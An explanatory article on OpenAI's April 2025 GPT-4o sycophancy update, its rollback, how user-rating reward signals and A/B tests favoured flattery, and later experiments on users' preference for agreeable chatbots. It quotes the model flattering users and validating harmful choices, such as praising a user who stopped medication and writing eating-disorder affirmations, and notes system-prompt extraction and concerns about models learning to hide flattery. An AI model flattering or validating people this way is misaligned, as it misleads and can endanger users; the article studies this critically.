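# GPT-4o: the 2025 sycophancy rollback and the user backlash over the model's retirement

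## GPT-4o, ChatGPT and the meaning of sycophancy

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, and for the next 451 days it was the default model in the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI changed it often during that time, and a change in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them so freely that the company withdrew the update within days. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, GPT-5, but brought GPT-4o back after users attached to it protested. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

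Summarized that briefly, the story looks like a conflict between customer preference and a safety correction. How well that description fits depends mainly on how users' ratings enter the development of a chat model, and on which customers could choose which models and when.

### One name, several models

OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) introduced GPT-4o as a flagship model that could work across audio, images and text in real time. For most people, the bigger news was that free users could use it. In *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, OpenAI promised them the intelligence of GPT-4 at greater speed. ChatGPT then had more than 100 million weekly users. A year later OpenAI estimated that it had 500 million, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), so a change of tone in the default model reached a great many people at once.

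GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025 and left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 641 days from its release to its removal, including the days in August 2025 when it was unavailable. No other model except the original ChatGPT model had been the default for so long.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a series of updates to GPT-4o after its launch. In August 2024 the company reported that users tended to prefer a new version, but admitted that it could not yet explain in detail how the answers differed. A November update made the model's writing more natural. The January 2025 version had more recent knowledge and used more emoji. The March version used fewer emoji, and early testers thought it better understood what they meant. The sycophantic update came on 25 April 2025, with "subtle changes" that were supposed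 to make the model more proactive in conversation. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of that failure, the company had made five major updates since launch that focused on personality and helpfulness.

OpenAI kept the name "GPT-4o" as it updated the model, so praise or blame for GPT-4o is ambiguous without a date. The users who asked for GPT-4o's return in August 2025 were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

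### How a chat model is made

The work starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, to guess the next word in many passages of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and styles of argument, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the first line of a letter of complaint, it will probably continue the letter rather than reply to it.

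In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on a much smaller collection of good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. At OpenAI, the example answers come from people or from existing models.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Each reward signal is a score for some quality of an answer. OpenAI's list of these qualities includes correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its own rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer.

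When these signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a gushing answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 90 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the gushing answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards gushing. The change in weights is enough to cause this, even though the accuracy scores are the same and nobody has asked for flattery. OpenAI's account does not give the actual weights, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for GPT-4o.

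ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI can turn these clicks into a reward signal, as it did in the April 2025 update. It also uses them in an A/B test shortly before a release, when it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But the same kind of feedback may be used both to train the model and to evaluate it. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training will favour flattery and the A/B test will show an improvement. Only a check that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a test set built to catch flattery or an experienced tester's judgment, can reveal the problem.

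The system prompt and memory can also change ChatGPT's manner without changing the underlying model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation and can rewrite. Memory consists of notes from a user's earlier conversations that ChatGPT draws on in later ones.

### What sycophancy means

In AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. Praise for a good essay sacrifices neither, so it is not sycophantic. A kind tone is not sycophantic either, and OpenAI's own rules call for a warm and empathetic default style.

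The mildest form of sycophancy is flattery. According to Georgetown Law, users reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". Another form is agreeing with a wrong opinion. For example, a model agrees with a user who insists that only volcanic activity forms mountains, even though it would have answered a neutral question correctly. The most serious form is validating a harmful choice. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

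Researchers had described sycophancy in language models well before OpenAI's April 2025 update. Georgetown Law's brief cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival AI company, that used 266 common misconceptions to test preference models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would like better. A non-negligible part of the time, these models ranked a well-written answer that endorsed the user's misconception above a correct answer that contradicted it. Developers commonly use preference models to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so the result showed one way ordinary training could produce sycophancy.

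The brief also cites research that found that models will accept false mathematical statements if the user asserts them first, and that sycophancy grows with model size. The second finding is more worrying because people turn to larger models for harder questions, where they are least able to notice a wrong answer that pleases them.

OpenAI also had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The document first appeared in May 2024, and by February 2025 the *Model Spec* (2025) had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI wrote there that the assistant's purpose is to be useful to people, which rules out flattery and constant agreement. The facts in an answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question, and someone who asks for criticism should get "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles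 out praise". One worked example concerns a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. The unacceptable reply compliments the poem without mentioning that it breaks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

OpenAI tightened these rules two weeks before the GPT-4o update that violated them. The February text had allowed white lies where a good conversational partner would need them, but it did not allow the model to assure a user who had cheated on his girlfriend that she would forgive him. The revision of 11 April 2025 ruled out even the white lies that people tell to make each other feel better.

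The rule against sycophancy was a default, however, and users could turn it off. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that users and developers can override most of the document, and the section on sycophancy carries "user" level authority. For the neighbouring rule against lying, the April text adds that the override has to be explicit. A user who asks only for encouragement can therefore have it, but a thumbs-up on a flattering answer is not such a request, because it shows only that the user liked the answer. The April update flattered users who had not asked for it, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites it as an example of the gap between the rules and the product.

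### Plans, the model picker and the API

Most people use ChatGPT without paying. When GPT-4o launched, free users could send a limited number of messages to it before ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5. Subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan for individuals, could send up to five times as many, and organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans could send more still. Pro is a higher tier for individuals.

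Paying subscribers could also choose their model. The model picker is a ChatGPT menu for selecting a model other than the default, and when GPT-5 became the default, OpenAI's notes described the picker as a feature of the paid tiers. Free users get whichever model OpenAI serves. A legacy model is an older model that stays on the menu after it stops being the default. Once GPT-4o became a legacy model, only paying customers could show a preference for it by selecting it, while free users who missed it could only complain or leave. This affects how to interpret the later protests and usage figures.

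Developers can also use OpenAI's models through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. OpenAI offers snapshots there, which are fixed versions with a date in the name. A company that builds on the GPT-4o snapshot of 20 November 2024 keeps getting that version even if the one in ChatGPT changes. OpenAI also offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version then in use in ChatGPT.

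In March 2025 OpenAI planned to turn the improved ChatGPT version into a dated snapshot within weeks, but, as Wu points out, it never did, so the November 2024 snapshot remained the most recent fixed version. When OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API in February 2026, the GPT-4o that people had been talking to in 2025 was no longer available there. Only the 2024 versions remained, without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory.

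Removal from ChatGPT and removal from the API are therefore separate events, and OpenAI treats ChatGPT users and developers differently. OpenAI's API retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for special variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. The company has not always given the full six months. OpenAI announced the end of the last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice of the final retirement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January for 13 February.

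### Timeline

- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes ChatGPT's default model.
- **12 August 2024:** OpenAI issues the first in a series of updates to GPT-4o under the same name.
- **12 February 2025:** OpenAI publishes a revised Model Spec with a section against sycophancy.
- **24–25 April 2025:** OpenAI rolls out the sycophantic update.
- **28–29 April 2025:** OpenAI restores the previous version of GPT-4o.
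- **7 August 2025:** GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default, and GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT.
- **August 2025, within days:** OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a legacy model after protests.
- **26 August 2025:** The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI.
- **27 September 2025:** The head of ChatGPT confirms that the service may move sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user selected.
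- **6 November 2025:** Two legal groups file seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.
- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **17 February 2026:** OpenAI removes chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.
- **23 October 2026:** Shutdown date that OpenAI set for the original May 2024 snapshot in the API.
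- **14 January 2027:** Shutdown date for the last two GPT-4o snapshots in the API.

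## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

OpenAI explained the failed update in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, was short, and a second post on 2 May described the training and review process in detail. In November 2025 the *New York Times* published a reconstruction, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and some feared for their jobs. The *Times* report contains more than OpenAI's posts about who objected and what the company wanted the update to achieve, but less about how the update was trained and reviewed.

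### How HH won

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By that spring, his product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different training recipes. They wanted a model with better intuition and stronger science and coding skills, and they were also improving ChatGPT's memory.

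OpenAI kept the handful of candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily when they had it. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the *Times* report gives the size of HH's lead.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of that team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

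The update, HH, had done well on OpenAI's tests and with users, but some of the company's experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI decided to launch it anyway, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The two accounts of the warning are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The existence of a Slack channel about sycophancy suggests that people had already identified the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed it outside the formal test, and OpenAI admitted that staff had been talking about sycophancy risks in GPT-4o "for a while".

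The launch is harder to defend if the testers had told colleagues that the model flattered people than if they had felt only a vague unease. OpenAI would then have overridden a specific warning about behaviour that its own Model Spec prohibited, rather than failed to follow up a weak one. The *Times* interviews favour this account, although they come from a few unnamed employees speaking after events had proved the warning right.

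Georgetown Law puts the launch in the context of cuts to safety work. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment safety team in May 2024. On 10 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing, and five days later OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it checks for before a release. These facts make the decision to launch less surprising, but they do not show that OpenAI would have stopped HH before the cuts, because it had no launch test for sycophancy that it could have cut.

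### Five days in April

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle and did little to announce it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day, an X user complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The word "lately" is a small hint that the flattery had started before the update.

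Screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery soon spread on X and Reddit. The developer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) records the most famous case, a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius", credited the user with having thought through production, safety and marketing, and, according to the title of the Reddit post, urged the user to put $30,000 into it. Another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT replied that, based on everything it had seen of them, they might be closer to that than they realised, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

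In a third case, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the example to Bloomberg.

All three users were probably testing or teasing the model, so their screenshots show how HH responded when invited to flatter them, but not how often it flattered users unprompted. There is also some evidence from ordinary use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, *Fortune* reporter Goldman (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for comments on ideas for an outline and finding it increasingly gushing, with praise such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether the chatbot would ever point out a second-rate idea.

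OpenAI monitored usage data and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it expected. Altman posted that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt. The company did not publish either version, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both, and Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

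Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found "an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" sentence in the prompt was not the cause, although it had seemed to be for about a day. Other observers reported that the sentence had been there for much longer. Nathan Lambert noted in his newsletter, Interconnects (2025), that OpenAI had released new model weights, the values set by training, along with the new prompt.

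A company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but changing the weights takes more training. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point on X while OpenAI was still working on the problem. He argued that nobody can simply switch off sycophancy once a model has learned it through training.

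On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to replace HH altogether. The ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. Engineers moved users back to the earlier model, spreading the move over about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. Free users came first, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would follow later that day.

### Back to GG

OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" but did not say which one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified it as the version from late March, which staff called GG. To Vima also reports that the company returned to a March version, and adds that the model remained sycophantic.

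*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names the November 2024 snapshot, which is probably a mistake. OpenAI's release notes list a 27 March version directly before HH. The two are easy to confuse because the November 2024 model was the newest fixed version in the API.

Altman's post on Sunday 27 April had also covered GG, since the last couple of updates before it were HH and GG. By going back to GG, OpenAI restored a model that its chief executive had called too sycophantic the day before. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back any further because GG had improved the model's maths, science and coding.

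GG returned in a slightly different form from March. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in production, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the next default model. System prompts affect a model's answers less than training does, according to the same document. OpenAI's release notes list only one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it, an instruction about image generation on 12 May.

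HH was therefore fully deployed for about three days, and GG, with its new prompt, for more than three months. Much of the harm that families and reporters later blamed on GPT-4o involved versions that stayed in use. The rollback removed the flattery that users had noticed and mocked, but not the milder kind that most of them had experienced since March.

### How the training produced flattery

The April update added a reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The toy example of the weak business plan, with its invented scores, shows how little extra weight such a signal may need. The candid answer scored 0.8 on the primary signal, which stands here for accuracy, and 0.4 with users. The flattering answer scored 0.5 and 0.9. Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to the user signal:

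- Candid answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The totals are equal when 0.8*w* = 0.3, or *w* = 0.375. Training favours the candid answer if users' approval has less than 37.5 percent of the weight, and the flattering one if it has more.

The toy example also shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the user signal starts with 30 percent of the weight, and engineers are considering two changes that would each add five points. Either change alone raises the weight to 35 percent, and the candid answer still scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Both together raise it to 40 percent, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Engineers who test the changes one at a time will miss the problem.

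The April update, HH, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

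There is less evidence about the other changes. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly, and it did not explain how fresher data would contribute. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that retrained the model without one of the changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people in the war room settled on the simpler explanation that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

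Users' ratings may favour flattery partly because users are judging replies to their own questions. When developers pay people to compare answers, they can have one person write the question and another judge the replies. Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both, especially when that person is the user. For example, someone who has just shared a business plan is not a neutral judge of a reply that praises it.

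The use of thumbs clicks in training was new, which surprised Willison, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI already trained its models on users' preferences in another way, which the *Wall Street Journal*'s Sam Schechner and colleagues described in a December 2025 article, reposted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two answers and asked which was better. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal, an approach staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model described it as teaching a language model to have the same preferences as the users, then training the chatbot to get the highest possible score from that model.

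Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. After that success, engineers kept using the user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

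If this reporting is right, users' approval already had real influence over GPT-4o before OpenAI added the thumbs data, as in the toy example, where it starts at 30 percent. That would also explain why GG flattered people. HH extended an approach that OpenAI had been taking for about a year.

### Why the reviews missed it

OpenAI puts an update through offline evaluations, expert checks, safety evaluations and an A/B test. In April 2025 none of these measured sycophancy.

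In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of prompts and scores its answers for maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. But a personality test can reward warmth without checking how the model responds to a user who is wrong. OpenAI conceded that its tests were not "broad or deep enough" to catch the fault.

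OpenAI could easily have found a suitable sycophancy test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to sets of sycophancy questions that anyone can download. OpenAI had researched related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made this research part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was also working on sycophancy tests and decided after HH that it had to speed up this work.

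Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether malicious users could get dangerous output from the model. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It measured some kinds of model misbehaviour, including hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to block releases. HH's fault appeared when ordinary users talked about themselves and their ideas, and no blocking test covered that.

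**Expert checks.** OpenAI's expert testers did notice the fault, but they could offer only an impression, while the automated tests and the A/B test showed good results. OpenAI's process for reviewing behaviour was also less formal than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the two kinds of test overrule the expert testers.

HH's flattery probably helped it win the A/B test, since the test relied on the same kind of approval as the new training signal. According to the *Times*, the test also determined which of several candidates would go forward. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the best-liked one would tend to select the most flattering.

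The form of the test made the problem worse. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, suggested that users probably prefer the more flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but hate flattery when it is everywhere. Someone comparing two answers sees one compliment, but would see dozens over a weekend of use. Averages can also hide rare harm. If 999 users in 1,000 enjoy the praise and one stops taking necessary medication because of it, the average rating still goes up.

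OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is plausible, but HH won on daily returns as well as quick clicks, and daily returns are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A longer trial might have shown users getting tired of the praise, as many on X did within two days, or coming back even more. People may return to a product because it is useful or because it is hard to leave alone, and the return rate does not show which.

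In April, the A/B testers liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it good for brainstorming, while others found it off-putting (VentureBeat, 2025). Neither group was a representative sample, because the testers were few and reacted to single answers, and the people who complained online had chosen to do so. OpenAI still withdrew HH after a weekend of complaints, so the safety correction matched what the most vocal users wanted. It went against the customer preference that OpenAI had measured in ratings and return visits.

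### The critics

Some critics thought OpenAI should have anticipated the sycophancy. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned in 2021 of "sycophants", AI models that tell people what they want to hear. A year later, Anthropic researchers reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments supply the reward, does not remove sycophancy and may give models an incentive to keep it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman he was concerned that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and pointed to the rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec.

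Others doubted that a rollback would solve much. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI group at Stanford, expected that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, warned that tuning models to please people makes them unable to disagree with those people, and said that other companies had the same problem.

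Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that a more skilful sycophant would be harder to catch. Adler described how training could produce such a model, since a developer who penalises flattery may teach the model to avoid it only when it would be obvious.

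This objection has some force against OpenAI's whole response, because users noticed the problem with HH when its flattery became absurd. A much less gushing update might not have been withdrawn. GG is evidence of this, since it was in service for four weeks before HH without a comparable outcry. A good sycophancy test would therefore have to detect flattery that users do not mind, which a company that relies on complaints will miss.

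Jang partly agreed with the critics in answers on Reddit. Jang said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, and that system prompts are too blunt a tool to teach a model to disagree gracefully. The company would rely more on training and build finer measures of sycophancy, which would need to distinguish supportive remarks from uncritical agreement.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

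In its 29 April post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and create new ways for the public to influence its default behaviour. Its 2 May post added changes to the review process. Most importantly, behavioural issues such as hallucination, deception and personality could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was qualitative. OpenAI also promised to give the expert checks more weight in the final decision.

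| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI published sycophancy scores and also used such a score as a reward in training. |
| Let problems of behaviour block a launch | Unclear. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in under a week, but only after release and because of a rise in content flags. |
| Extend the tests to other behaviour | Kept at least in part. In October 2025 OpenAI added new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. |
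| Let volunteers try some updates first, in an "alpha" phase | OpenAI's release notes up to May 2026 mention no such phase. |
| Announce even subtle changes, with known limitations | Kept in part. |
| Offer several default personalities | Kept by autumn 2025, when users could choose styles such as "candid" and "quirky", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Disputed. |

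OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy has the best evidence of follow-through. For GPT-5, the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then fed the scores back into training. This went further than a launch test because it added a signal against flattery to the mix of rewards that had failed in April. The scores are OpenAI's own, however, and later measurements are needed to judge whether GPT-5 flattered people less. In July 2025, before the scores came out, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification.

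OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. A June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode came with a list of known limitations, as promised. But on 10 January 2026 the company reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two settings, because users preferred faster answers, and by mistake also reduced it at a third setting, which people choose when they want the model to think for longer. The release notes record both changes in an entry dated 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

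The dispute over user feedback is more serious because the April failure began there. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user-feedback signals from becoming too powerful. But in December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals". He added that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. According to the article that Low reposted, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump.

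Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI was doubling down on user feedback even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted words do not go that far, since better use of a signal could include correcting for its known bias. An OpenAI spokeswoman also said that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. But LM Arena ranks models by which of two answers a visitor prefers, which is much the same kind of evidence that had favoured HH. A company trying to top that ranking has a continuing reason to give users' approval more weight, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it gets.

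## Do people prefer flattering answers? The experiments

In OpenAI's A/B test, people liked HH's answers and came back to it more often, but within days of the launch many users were mocking it. Both reactions are evidence of preference, because "preference" can mean three things. A rating is a quick judgement of one answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. A return visit shows that someone used the chatbot again, but not why. A reflective judgement is what a person thinks of the chatbot's advice after considering it, ideally once they know how it worked out.

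Suppose someone quarrels with a sister and asks ChatGPT who was right. ChatGPT takes the user's side, and the user clicks thumbs-up and comes back a week later to ask about a quarrel at work. A year later, still not speaking to the sister, the user may wish ChatGPT had been franker. Ratings can also fail to predict return visits. A user may give a blunt answer a thumbs-down but still come back because it was useful, or may enjoy praise on the first day and find it irritating by the twentieth.

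### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o, on 11,587 prompts. Each prompt described something the user had done or was thinking of doing, and another language model judged whether each reply endorsed the action. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsing replies divided by the number that took a clear side.

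On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models' average was 48 percent higher (49 percent in the abstract). This is probably a gap in percentage points, since the article's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate. That would put the models near 87 percent. The rate excludes replies that took no side, and the typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the requests.

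The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had voted the writer at fault, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. On a third set, which described harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

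Reddit voters have their own norms, but the results held up when Cheng and colleagues used paid online raters as the baseline instead.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit voters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

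The live conversation was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more "in the right". Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, was half a point lower, a reduction of about 10 percent, compared with 21 and 28 percent in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received a supportive one.

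Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Nobody tracked whether they did.

The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported two of these experiments, with 1,604 people. The journal version added one in which the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of a reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The journal version also changed the preprint's claim that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI to "almost anyone."

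The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot, because in practice people read neutral replies as quiet approval. Participants met either a chatbot that took their side or one that took the other side, so the higher ratings for the supportive one could mean that people enjoy support, or only that they dislike criticism. If they only dislike criticism, making an already agreeable model more agreeable might not raise its ratings.

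### More flattery is not always more popular

Three later studies included a middle option. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four personas on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One kept the model's ordinary manner, one told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two made it mildly and strongly sycophantic. They then repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first persona stayed correct 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

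Almost 400 people used the personas in two studies. Half discussed topics such as a four-day working week, and half got comments on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to remain respectful. The sycophantic personas did no better than the ordinary one on either measure, but each persona had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed a modest advantage.

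*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a much larger sample of 1,510 Americans, who made decisions in economic tasks, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest some savings. Before deciding, participants sometimes talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had either ordinary instructions or instructions to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The extra sycophancy lowered the chatbot's usefulness rating by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and its enjoyment rating by 0.03. It also made participants 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. These effects are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they go against the idea that users always want more sycophancy.

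Conlon and Schwardmann also found that ordinary chatbots did less damage to people's decisions than experts expected. Although 62 percent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the way the participant was leaning, talking to it moved people away from their starting positions, apparently because even a biased adviser can mention something a person has overlooked. This narrowed the gap between the two camps by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same.

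This contradicts the findings on personal conflicts less than it may seem to. People have little pride at stake when they estimate a tax bill or price a lottery ticket, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have a stronger effect when a question involves a person's identity or ego.

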